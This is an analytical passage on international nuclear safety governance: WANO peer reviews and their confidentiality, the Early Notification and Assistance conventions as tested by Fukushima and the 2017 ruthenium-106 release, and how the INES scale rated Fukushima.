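Operators review one another's plants far more often than the IAEA does. Members of WANO, the operators' own association, must host a review about every four years. That means roughly 40 reviews a year worldwide, while the IAEA carries out six to eight OSART missions. WANO gives each report only to the plant's owner and to WANO's regional centres.

### Why operators founded their own body

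After Three Mile Island, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates its members' plants. Chernobyl persuaded operators elsewhere to do something similar. Zack Pate, who had run INPO and then chaired WANO, described WANO's origins to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002). A little over a year after Chernobyl, senior executives from 29 countries met in Paris, and nearly all agreed they needed an international safety organisation. A committee under Lord Marshall, who headed the main British electricity company, chose the organisation's name that December. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, 144 companies signed a charter in 1989 that committed each to provide information as well as receive it.

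That commitment dealt with an objection the IAEA had struggled with for years, that incident reports contained commercial secrets. Operators were more willing to share these reports with other operators who had similar secrets to protect, in an association without government members. WANO does not lobby or advise on reactor design.

WANO also has members in countries that have stayed outside the treaties. Iran joined in March 2002, while the Bushehr plant was under construction, but has never joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. By 2024 WANO's members had 460 reactors, including 60 under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*.

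### Four regional centres and a London office

The members meet every two years in a general assembly, which elects an honorary president. The Governing Board sets policy. WANO's *Governance and structure* lists its members as three from each regional centre, plus the chairman, the president and the chief executive. The London office oversees the work, and the regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo carry out most of it, each under its own board. WANO has been turning its Shanghai support centre into a fifth regional centre, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*.

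Members don't always join the nearest centre. When Pate spoke in 2002, every member of the Moscow centre with a reactor ran at least one of Russian design. Romania had joined the Atlanta centre because its plant used Canadian technology and Canada belonged to that centre. Grouping plants by technology gives them reviewers who know their type of reactor and often their language. It also lets the regions diverge in how strictly they judge plants. Pate described London as "literally" a coordinating centre and was already trying to strengthen it. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident, WANO further strengthened London's role in overseeing the regions.

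### A review from preparation to follow-up

Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at the Zaporizhzhia plant, joined his first WANO review in 2013 and described the process in *Nuclear Engineering International*. The reviewers judge a plant against WANO's *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which he likened to a description of an ideal nuclear station. A plant that meets every legal requirement can still fall short of this standard. The document covers individual departments, such as operations, maintenance, chemistry and training, and matters that cut across them, such as equipment reliability, fire protection and emergency preparedness.

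The team leader must have reached the level of plant manager and have at least ten years in the industry. Up to 25 others come from member companies, if possible at least one from each region. Each must have at least five years' experience and have worked as a supervisor or in a more senior post. About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its procedures, organisation charts, self-assessments, performance data and analyses of past events. The leader and a few colleagues also make a preliminary visit.

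The full team then spends at least ten long working days at the plant. Reviewers work in pairs, each covering one area and guided by a member of the plant's staff. They watch people at work, including control room crews in the simulator, interview staff and check documents. The team meets every day to compare notes. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) explained that the team challenges each observation by asking "so what". A reviewer who has seen a ladder leaning against a pump, for example, would have to convince the others that it could matter for safety.

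The team groups the remaining observations into "areas for improvement", meaning gaps between the plant's practice and excellence that harm or could harm safety or reliability. For each, it sets out the facts, how widespread the problem is, what it could lead to and the likely causes. The plant's managers first go through the facts with the team so that nobody disputes them later. At the exit meeting, the reviewers present the main problems directly to the company's chief executive, who can commit money and staff to solving them.

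Staff at the regional centre check the quality of the findings. WANO then gives the plant a numerical safety rating relative to the world's other plants. The centre can send experts to help with the harder problems. About two years later, a smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, returns to see whether the corrections have worked. A new full review follows about two years after that. WANO reviews new reactors before their first chain reaction and again two years after they connect to the grid.

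### Which of INPO's pressures WANO has

WANO modelled its reviews closely on INPO's evaluations, but INPO can put far more pressure on a weak plant. American utilities gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members", according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO rates each plant, and its leaders read out the ratings to a gathering of the industry's chief executives. The ratings also affect the plant's insurance premiums. A company can hardly avoid this by changing insurers, because one mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, as the rating agency AM Best noted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

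| Source of pressure | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Members commit to meeting its objectives and criteria | Members must host reviews |
| Performance data | Members can compare themselves with others | Members can compare themselves with others |
| Rating | Fellow chief executives hear it | The company's own chief executive receives it in confidence |
| Insurance | The rating affects premiums | WANO has described no such effect |
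| Training | Formal accreditation | No formal accreditation |
| National regulator | One, which can shut any member's plant | About thirty, of uneven strength |

WANO also uses the milder forms of pressure. Pate called the exchange of performance data "highly motivational". Managers wanted to know which quarter of the world's plants they were in, and those near the bottom contacted better plants on their own initiative. Peter Prozesky, WANO's chief executive from 2016, considered the numerical rating a significant step towards holding members to account. But a Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) article on the reforms describes the rating as confidential feedback to chief executives, so managers come under pressure from their own bosses, not from the rest of the industry.

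The pressures on American operators work partly because the companies share a regulator, an insurer and a public, and one company's accident could bring new rules for all of them. An executive of a Chinese state company has less reason to worry about a Spanish executive's opinion. WANO also cannot credibly threaten to expel anyone, since an expelled plant would lose the help it needed most.

INPO may be losing influence over its own industry. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several reactor start-ups were reluctant to join. Some critics think INPO serves its largest members. The blogger Devanney calls it a monopoly controlled by the big utilities and says a plant's dues are about the same as its liability insurance premium. Peer pressure depends on all the important operators being members. Every commercial operator now belongs to WANO,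 but INPO's membership may be less complete in a few years.

### What WANO had reviewed at TEPCO

WANO teams visited TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, six times before the accident, not counting follow-ups. In its 2013 reform plan, TEPCO listed two reviews of Fukushima Daiichi, one of Fukushima Daini, two of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and one of its head office. The IAEA had never sent a review team to Fukushima Daiichi.

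The outside reviewers mostly recommended improvements in operations, maintenance and radiation control, and TEPCO acted on each recommendation, but the lessons did not spread beyond the department concerned. Some review or audit was always under way, and staff found that follow-up visits disrupted their normal work. They therefore tried to avoid findings, and dealt neatly with any they received before moving on. This is the company's own account, written when it wanted to show that it had changed, but it had little reason to invent such an unflattering detail.

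TEPCO also had a warning from its own experience in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe flooded part of Fukushima Daiichi's first unit and disabled an emergency diesel generator in a room shared with the second unit. The company separated the emergency power equipment in newer units but left the older ones unchanged. It later inferred that many of its staff had thought changing them would be hugely expensive and unnecessary. WANO's reviewers may never have considered this problem because, as Prozesky acknowledged, their scope before 2011 excluded both the accidents a plant had to be designed to withstand and anything worse.

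INPO investigated the accident at TEPCO's request and found that the company's two Fukushima plants had been in good condition on the morning of 11 March 2011, with "well-maintained equipment and well-organized work spaces" (INPO, 2012). Experienced plant managers are good at assessing such things in ten days, but judging the height of the sea wall and the position of the generators required knowledge of tsunamis and design.

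### What changed after Fukushima

WANO set up a commission soon after the Fukushima accident. In October 2011 its members unanimously backed the commission's recommendations, which WANO turned into 12 projects. WANO was already shortening the interval between plant reviews from six years to four by the time hosting them became a requirement of membership. It now also reviews members' head offices every six years, examining how decisions about money, staff and oversight affect the plants. WANO can count another body's review towards a member's obligation if it is as rigorous as its own. Reviewers now also examine preparations for severe accidents and the cooling of spent fuel. When something newsworthy happens at a plant, WANO sends chief executives a short report.

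The project on design is the most relevant to Fukushima Daiichi. Reviewers now check whether a plant properly manages the design features its safety depends on, but they still do not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it. When asked whether the new methods would have picked up the problems at Fukushima, Prozesky said only that WANO "would have a better chance now". A team today might notice that a plant had no plan for losing all its power, but it would not necessarily question an operator's estimate of the largest possible tsunami, which remains a matter for the regulator.

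WANO has since added continuous monitoring. Each quarter it collects about 60 indicators from more than 400 reactors, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing. Naoki Chigusa, the chief executive, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* that staff had used machine learning to search more than 1,000 past review reports for early signs of serious trouble. This should help WANO spot declining performance at a plant well before its next review. It will help less with rare external hazards, such as flooding at a plant built too close to the sea, because the indicators come from problems that earlier reviewers recorded.

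### Do reviewed plants improve?

No published study appears to have measured whether WANO's reviews make plants safer. In *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) attributed this partly to WANO disclosing so little about the results that researchers have trouble linking reviews to outcomes. They compared Japan, China and South Korea using public figures for the share of time reactors were available, but presented these figures as context, not proof of cause.

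Wahlström and his colleagues came closest to studying the process from outside, though they relied on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff. In 2003 they found that the same observations kept recurring, and suggested that findings might be too abstract to help with everyday work, that some reflected dilemmas with no good solution, or that plants were too busy with urgent tasks. WANO's staff confirmed the problem and had no clear view of how to solve it. This was before the post-Fukushima reforms, but TEPCO's account of staff dealing with findings one by one suggests the pattern continued for some years.

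Pate reported more encouraging figures, with the lowest quarter of the world's reactors rising from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001 on an index combining several performance indicators. The reviews can explain only part of this rise, because WANO ran its first pilot review, at Paks in Hungary, in 1992 and had covered 62% of plants by 2000. It had hoped to reach every plant by 2005 and announced that it had done so in 2010.

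That slow start could still be useful to researchers. Every plant now has reviews at the same interval, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison, but there was one in the 1990s. WANO has performance data for both groups, and only WANO could supply it. As with OSART missions, the volunteers may have been the better-run plants, so a researcher would have to compare each plant's trend before and after its first review.

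### Russian members since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested whether operators could cooperate regardless of what their governments did. Energoatom, which runs Ukraine's nuclear plants, had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989. It had already arranged for the Paris centre to carry out its reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the invasion, WANO's board moved the company and all its plants to Paris, as Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reported. The closed Chornobyl plant followed in July. According to a Ukrainian account by Espreso, the final reason for the move was that the Moscow centre had not issued any statement condemning Russia's actions.

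WANO kept its Russian members. The head of Rosenergoatom, which operates Russia's nuclear plants, attended WANO's 2024 general meeting in Abu Dhabi, according to TASS. In April 2026 WANO's Moscow centre held a meeting on repair documents at a Russian plant, with participants from India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus (Construction World, *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*, 2026). By contrast, the EUR Association, in which European utilities agree on requirements for future reactors, suspended Rosenergoatom.

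Suspending a member carried different risks for the two associations. Excluding a company from talks on future designs reduces its influence, but cutting it off from reports of other plants' accidents and near misses could make its existing reactors more dangerous to their neighbours. Cutting Russia off would also have hurt operators of Russian-designed plants in other countries, who rely on the Moscow centre for reviewers familiar with their reactors. This is a good argument for keeping Russia in, but it leaves WANO with no way to respond to a member whose parent company has taken over another member's plant.

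WANO's effort to keep its members united limits what its board says about the war in Ukraine. Its *Written resolution of World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2024) called military activity around nuclear plants an "unacceptable risk" without naming Russia. The board promised to support both Zaporizhzhia and the Kursk plant in Russia, and promised that no member's plant would become isolated. Two years earlier Ingemar Engkvist, then chief executive, had said that WANO would normally schedule a review of Zaporizhzhia at once, but had to wait until its people were safe there (World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). Even then, reviewers would have to deal with managers whom Russia appointed, although the board assigned the plant to WANO's Paris centre as part of Energoatom.

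### What secrecy buys

Kovynev and Prozesky both defended confidentiality much as members of the Convention do, arguing that people say less when outsiders will read the result. Prozesky added that regulators enforce the minimum standards, so the public does not need WANO's reports to know whether a plant is acceptable. Wahlström and his colleagues broadly agreed, and thought the IAEA's reports on plants were often "quite diplomatic" because people expected them to become public.

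The paper also contains evidence on the other side. WANO's team leaders are supposed to make blunt statements reasonably diplomatic. And one of the harshest reviews the paper mentions, of the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro in the 1990s, led the company to shut several plants for long periods, and the company posted its full text online. This was not a WANO review, but it shows that reviewers can be frank in a report the public will read, at least when the owner wants the truth.

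Confidentiality also protects the company more than the employee. Staff at TEPCO still tried to avoid findings even though the reports were secret, because findings brought them extra work and follow-up visits. Prozesky's argument that regulators ensure minimum standards are met is reasonable where the regulator is strong. It did not hold in Japan, where the regulator had let TEPCO largely regulate itself and the public had no independent report against which to check the company's assurances.

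Outsiders cannot establish what WANO's teams told TEPCO before 2011, beyond what TEPCO has chosen to describe. TEPCO may have ignored a warning about severe accidents without any public consequence, or the teams may not have given one, in which case WANO has never had to explain why to anyone but its members. "Transparency" was one of WANO's post-Fukushima projects, but it meant sharing more information among members. In 2024 the members elected TEPCO's president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa, as president of WANO. Electrical India's *WANO Appoints T. Kobayakawa as the New President* noted that TEPCO had shared its lessons from the accident with operators worldwide.

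Without disclosing any interviews, WANO could publish the number of overdue reviews, the share of areas for improvement that plants had fixed by the two-year follow-up, and the distribution of its ratings across the world's plants. Yearly figures would let outsiders see whether the worst plants were catching up. WANO would have to leave out regional breakdowns, which might identify members with only one or two plants, but the totals for some 400 reactors would not identify any member.

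## Notification and assistance after an accident

On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, radioactive particles on workers' shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden. Staff looked for a leak at their own plant and found none. Other stations in Sweden and Finland were measuring the same material, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east, so Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow whether there had been an accident. Soviet officials did not confirm one. That evening Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, but not when it had happened or how much radioactivity had escaped.

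The Early Notification Convention, which governments adopted that September, leaves the state where the accident happens to judge whether it has to warn others.

### When a state has to warn others

Article 1 of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets the conditions for it to apply. An accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity, radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list covers any reactor "wherever located", including those on submarines, as well as fuel and waste plants, transport, radioactive sources in medicine and industry, and radioisotope power supplies on satellites.

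The treaty does not define "radiological safety significance" by a dose or a quantity, or name anyone to decide whether a release reaches that level. In practice the state with the damaged plant decides, because in the first hours nobody else has the facts.

If that state decides that the duty applies, it must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that the release may physically affect what has happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply the details it has:

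- the facility involved, the cause and how the accident may develop
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
- weather and water conditions, and the results of radiation monitoring
- the protective measures it has taken or planned outside the site
- how it expects the release to behave over time

The IAEA passes the warning on to other governments and gives the details to any that ask. A state that has provided these details must also answer further questions from affected countries, as far as is reasonably practicable. Article 6 imposes this duty only on a state "providing information", so a government that has notified nobody has no duty under that article to answer affected countries.

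The Early Notification Convention does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents that the treaty does not cover, and in 1986 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would voluntarily report accidents involving weapons. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year of talks, but any state can opt out of this procedure when it joins.

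The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so a month after its adoption. OECD NEA (2020) counted 133 parties, including Euratom and three United Nations agencies.

### Asking for help

The Convention on Assistance applies to any nuclear or radiological emergency, whatever its cause. The state that asks for help directs the work on its own territory and pays for it unless the helpers offer it free. Brazil used the new treaty in 1987, after four people died because scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source.

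The IAEA runs both treaties through its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which has an officer on call day and night. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all times. In 2011 the centre sent official messages to these contact points by fax and through a password-protected website, which it has since replaced with a system called USIE. A separate system, IRMIS, collects readings from national radiation monitors. For help on the ground, the centre can call on a network of national teams that governments have registered in advance. Elena Buglova, who headed the centre, put the number of registered states at 22 in a talk about the Fukushima accident. (Buglova (2013), in *IAEA Incident and Emergency System and IAEA's response to accident*, also gives the hours of the first messages.)

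Governments practise using the system in exercises called ConvEx. The simplest only test whether contact points reply. In the largest, held every few years, dozens of countries respond to a simulated accident for a day or more. Romania hosted one in June 2025, with a simulated accident at its Cernavodă plant. These drills reveal wrong telephone numbers and slow procedures, but they always begin with a government reporting its accident, so they do not test whether a government would report a real one.

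### Japan's messages in March 2011

The IAEA's earthquake specialists were the first to alert its emergency staff to the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The times below are converted to Japanese time and come from Buglova's talk and IAEA (2011), the Agency's report to its Board.

| Time in Japan | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | Earthquake |
| 15:42 | Fukushima Daiichi has lost its power supply after the tsunami; in Vienna, an earthquake specialist alerts the emergency manager |
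| 16:21 | The IAEA reaches the Japanese regulator, NISA |
| 16:48 | The IAEA offers help |
| 17:06 | The IAEA posts NISA's first message on the restricted website |
| 19:39 | The IAEA faxes NISA's ministry for details, including the class of emergency |
| 12 March, 02:03 | The IAEA posts a fifth message |
| 05:02 | The IAEA posts its first status report, one page long |

Japan's messages about the Fukushima Daiichi accident went out quickly, but their content was poor. NISA's first message was available to governments less than an hour and a half after the plant lost power. On the first night, the IAEA's public updates relayed Japan's information that the tsunami had disabled the diesel generators and that no radiation had escaped. By later estimates, fuel in Unit 1 was already melting that evening, but TEPCO did not confirm a meltdown until May.

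NISA depended on TEPCO for the information it passed on. In June, Japan's report to the IAEA acknowledged that the government and TEPCO had communicated poorly in the early stages, according to Kyodo News' *Japan says failed to act swiftly in nuclear crisis* (2011).

The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, complained publicly in the first week that he lacked detailed information, and flew to Tokyo on 17 March. In his report to the Board, he used milder language, saying he had gone partly to stress the importance of transparency and timely official information, and had sent liaison officers to "facilitate and improve communication" with NISA. An IAEA team also began taking its own radiation measurements, including some close to the plant. Neighbouring governments also complained. When TEPCO began releasing thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea on 4 April, South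 Korea protested that Japan had not consulted it.

According to a footnote in the Agency's report, Japan supplied its information under Article 3, the voluntary one. The treaty written because of Chernobyl therefore did not formally oblige anyone to report the worst accident since. The report does not explain why Japan used Article 3. Japan may have judged that the release would not matter for health in any other country, and doses abroad did turn out to be very small. But nobody could have known that on 11 March, when three reactors were without cooling and the winds of the following days were uncertain.

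Japan did not invoke the Assistance Convention either, although 22 countries and the European Commission offered help through the IAEA. It accepted help directly from other governments, especially the United States.

The emergency centre works in the same way whether or not a state invokes the treaties, so it still operated around the clock for 54 days, with 230 staff taking turns. By the end of 2011 it had issued more than 130 status reports. It published only what Japan and other official sources had confirmed, which limited its usefulness. In the Action Plan of September 2011, governments told the Agency to add its own analysis and a forecast of how an emergency might develop.

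### Ruthenium over Europe

In early October 2017, air filters across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission that is not normally in the air. IRSN (2018), then France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, listed detections in 31 countries, at levels from a few millionths of a becquerel to about 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre. Someone who breathed air with one becquerel per cubic metre for a year would receive 0.5 millisieverts, half the annual limit for the public. The European levels were much lower and lasted days, so they were harmless, but the ruthenium had spread over so large an area that the original release must have been substantial.

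A damaged reactor would have released many other substances as well, so the evidence pointed to a plant that processes spent fuel or makes radioactive sources. To find the region, IRSN tested 720 possible release points from the Atlantic to western Siberia. For each one, it used weather data to simulate how the material would have spread and calculated the release that would best explain 368 readings from 161 stations. For points between the Volga and the Urals, more than 40% of the simulated values fell within a factor of two of the measured ones. The share dropped to about 30% at the border between Russia and Ukraine and below 20% towards western Europe. Even the best fit is loose, but the difference between regions is clear.

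Mayak, a large reprocessing complex in the southern Urals, lies in that area. Roshydromet, Russia's weather service, reported the highest ground deposits anywhere. It measured about 340 becquerels per square metre at Metlino, near Mayak, on 26 and 27 September, compared with 78 in Kraków and 20 in Stockholm a week later. The Russian figures are inconsistent, however. For the same day at Argayash, also in the southern Urals, Roshydromet gave 15.6 in one bulletin and 115.55 in another.

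Traces of a second, shorter-lived isotope of ruthenium indicated that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years before. Based on 1,100 air readings and 200 deposit readings, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, suggested that Mayak may have been processing unusually fresh fuel to make a cerium source for a neutrino experiment in Italy. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, examined the stable ruthenium on a filter from Vienna. Its isotope proportions matched spent fuel from Russian-designed civilian power reactors, not the production of weapons plutonium. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one such reactor type, the VVER-440. This is strong circumstantial evidence, and no other explanation fits it as well, but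 nobody outside Russia has taken measurements inside the plant.

### What Russia and the IAEA said

Russia denied that Mayak was the source. Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* argued that stations in western Europe and the southern Urals had recorded ruthenium at the same time and at similar levels, and that the highest values came from Slovakia and Romania, some 3,000 kilometres from Mayak. The Moscow Times (2017) quoted Rafael Harutyunyan, deputy director of IBRAE, a Russian nuclear safety institute, as saying that a leak at Mayak would have left concentrations "hundreds of thousands of times the norm" in the soil around it. The investigators suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere.

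Rosatom's comparison of air readings is technically flawed because a filter gives an average for the whole time it is in place. In IRSN's example, two filters are exposed to the same cloud for one day. The one removed after a day shows 42 millibecquerels per cubic metre, and the one left for a week shows 5.9. Romania changed its filters several times a day while most European sites did so weekly, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, so its peaks were bound to look high. Romania's readings also showed the cloud crossing the country from east to west. The IAEA had meanwhile looked into the satellite theory and found that no satellite carrying ruthenium-106 had come down in that period, according to IRSN (2017).

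*Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* describes how the IAEA's emergency centre collected and compiled data from monitoring networks. The centre also asked 43 countries in the region whether an event on their territory could explain the release. None reported one, and Russia cited Rosatom's statement that there had been no incidents at its sites. The Agency could not take the matter further because it cannot inspect a plant without an invitation, and its duty under the convention to pass on warnings and details begins only when a state reports an accident.

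The public saw little of this work. The IAEA marked its *Status of Measurements of Ru-106 and Ru-103 in Europe* (2017) as free for public use but released it only to registered users of USIE. According to Safecast, a volunteer monitoring group, an earlier compilation became public because a Russian energy blog leaked it to argue that it cleared Russia. The cloud had passed over Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters, and the data published with the 2019 study, *Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017*, include a reading of 41.6 millibecquerels per cubic metre there on 2 and 3 October.

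IBRAE set up an international commission with experts from six other European countries. At its first meeting, in January 2018, the members agreed that the release had been large and that neither a satellite nor a medical source could explain it, according to IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018). They also accepted, as a hypothesis, that an incident had occurred during the treatment of fuel about two years old. But Russia's regulator maintained that its inspections had found no incident at Mayak or at Dimitrovgrad, another nuclear site in the area. The second meeting, in April, ended without a joint conclusion on the source. European regulators asked to take measurements on site, but the request "did not receive a positive answer", according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*.

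Russia may not have broken the Early Notification Convention even if Mayak was the source. The convention covers reprocessing plants, and the material certainly crossed borders. But the doses abroad were insignificant, so Russia could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for any other state.

### Warning and detection

The trigger for notification is weak because the government that judges whether it has been met is also the one a warning would embarrass. It has to decide early, when the operator may not know how much material has escaped, and it can always convince itself that the material will stay within its borders. If it does not notify and the release turns out to be small, it faces no legal consequence and may never have to explain itself.

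A 1987 Euratom decision uses a different trigger, requiring an EU member state to notify the others when it decides on widespread measures to protect its own population in a radiological emergency. Other states can see a town being evacuated, so they can tell whether the duty applied. Under such a rule, Japan would have had to notify other states on the evening of 11 March, when it ordered people near the plant to leave. The rule would not have helped in 2017, because Russia announced no protective measures. The Action Plan asked governments to consider proposals to amend the Early Notification Convention, but the convention's text has not changed since 1986.

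Monitoring has changed far more since 1986, when Sweden detected the Chernobyl fallout partly by luck. By 2017 European laboratories could detect millionths of a becquerel, and many of them exchanged results through an informal network called the Ring of Five, without waiting for governments. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban also runs monitoring stations worldwide. After Fukushima, it and 37 states gave their data to the IAEA.

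Independent monitoring means that a state can no longer count on hiding a large release, and it lets neighbours check for themselves whether their food and air are safe. It cannot replace a warning. Iodine tablets work best just before exposure or within hours of it, but the ruthenium detected in 2017 had been in the air for about a week before laboratories began to report it. Monitors abroad also cannot show whether a core is about to melt. Even when they detect a release, the state responsible may not admit it. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident within a day of the Swedish alarm, when much of Europe was measuring rising fallout. The radioactivity in 2017 was harmless and gone within weeks, and Russia faced few consequences for its denial.

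States can also withhold their readings. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed five Rosatom employees, and radiation briefly rose in a nearby town. Within days several Russian stations in the nuclear test-ban monitoring network stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary.

Since 2022 the emergency system has mostly dealt with war. The IAEA has published several hundred updates on Ukraine's nuclear sites, including its own assessments. It has been able to do this largely because it has staff at the plants, including Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine has also requested and received safety equipment through the Agency. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had no staff at the damaged buildings and relied on Iran's reports that radiation outside the sites had not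 risen. It could check those reports for the wider region against readings from neighbouring countries, which it receives through IRMIS. The Early Notification Convention covers accidents and does not mention attacks.

The drafters expected some governments to need their own monitoring equipment. Article 8 requires the IAEA, on request, to study a monitoring system for a country that has no nuclear activities and borders a state with a nuclear programme that has not joined the treaty. A country cannot make this request because a neighbour that has joined fails to report an accident.

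## How the INES scale rates accidents

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7, to describe events to the public. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency designed it in 1990, drawing on scales already in use in France and Japan. Nuclear accidents in the 1980s had attracted worldwide press coverage, and the designers wanted something like an earthquake scale that would mean the same in every country. They intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it.

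An INES rating has no legal consequences and does not trigger the duty to notify other states. The IAEA advises governments not to base evacuations on a rating, because it describes what has already happened.

### Three criteria and eight levels

Officials have to consider an event under three criteria and assign it the highest resulting level, according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

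The criterion for people and the environment is based on radiation doses for small events and on the amount of radioactive material released for large ones. A quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a large release, so doses would be misleading. In one of the manual's examples, the police evacuate everyone within two kilometres of a damaged reactor and nobody receives more than 1 millisievert. The event still rates Level 4 because of the size of the release.

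The criterion for barriers and controls applies only to reactors and other large facilities. It covers damage that stays inside the plant, such as melted fuel in an intact containment building.

The defence-in-depth criterion covers failures of safety layers that have harmed nobody. These are by far the most common events, and they can rate no higher than Level 3. Within that limit, officials can add a level if a single cause disabled several safety systems, or if poor procedures or a weak safety culture contributed.

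The table gives releases in terabecquerels (TBq, trillions of radioactive decays per second) of iodine-131, or the equivalent amount of other substances. The manual gives the boundaries of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq as approximate figures.

| Level | Name | Release to the air (TBq, iodine-131 equivalent) | Other ways to reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | None |
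| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Dozens of deaths from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Melting of more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel; several deaths from radiation |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | Escape of more than about 0.1% of a core's radioactive contents from the fuel; one death from radiation |
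| 3 | Serious incident | Not used | Non-fatal radiation injury; near-accident with no safety layers left |
| 2 | Incident | Not used | Dose above 10 millisieverts to a member of the public, or above the annual limit to a worker |
| 1 | Anomaly | Not used | Dose above the annual limit to a member of the public; minor failure of safety layers |
| 0 | Below scale | Not used | No safety significance |

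Very different accidents can therefore share a level. The 1957 Windscale fire in Britain is rated Level 5 because of the radioactive material it released. Three Mile Island has the same rating because much of the reactor's fuel melted, although its release was far too small for Level 4. The Goiânia accident in Brazil is rated Level 5 because four people died.

### Who assigns the rating

The country where an event happens rates it. In some countries the operator does this, subject to the regulator's approval, and in others the regulator does. The IAEA passes ratings on but does not correct them. More than 60 countries take part voluntarily, and the IAEA asks them to report events of Level 2 or above, or of international public interest, within 24 hours if possible. The NRC does not require American operators to use the scale, but rates events itself and sends the IAEA those that meet these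 criteria.

The scale excludes military activities, deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation, security-related events, and overdoses that patients receive during treatment. It is therefore unclear how it would apply if an attack caused a radioactive release at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

### The arithmetic for Fukushima

A becquerel of one substance can do far more harm than a becquerel of another, so the manual gives each substance a weight relative to iodine-131. Caesium-137 has a weight of 40, mainly because it stays in the ground and exposes people to radiation for decades, while iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Plutonium-239 has a weight of 10,000. Noble gases such as xenon count as zero because they disperse without settling.

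In April 2011 two Japanese bodies estimated the release from Fukushima Daiichi. NISA, the regulator, based its estimate on calculations of the reactors' condition. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that double-checked NISA's work, worked backwards from measurements of radioactivity in the environment. *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), issued by METI, the ministry above NISA, lists both estimates next to the figures for Chernobyl. The table adds the Windscale figures from the manual and a later TEPCO estimate of the release in March 2011.

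| Accident and source of estimate | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Caesium-137 × 40 | Total (TBq, iodine-131 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, IAEA manual | 500–700 | 20–40 | 800–1,600 | 1,300–2,300 |
| Fukushima, NISA | 130,000 | 6,100 | 244,000 | 374,000 |
| Fukushima, Nuclear Safety Commission | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 |
| Fukushima, TEPCO | 500,000 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 900,000 |
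| Chernobyl, METI | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA rounded its total to 370,000 TBq, more than seven times the Level 7 threshold. The iodine alone would have been enough for Level 7, whatever weight was given to caesium. Chernobyl's release was about 100 times the threshold. NISA's estimate for Fukushima is 7% of Chernobyl's release and the Commission's is 12%, which is why Japan announced "approximately 10 percent". TEPCO's estimate is about 17%. Adding its figure for caesium-134, which has a weight of 3, would raise TEPCO's total only to 930,000 TBq.

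### From Level 4 to Level 7

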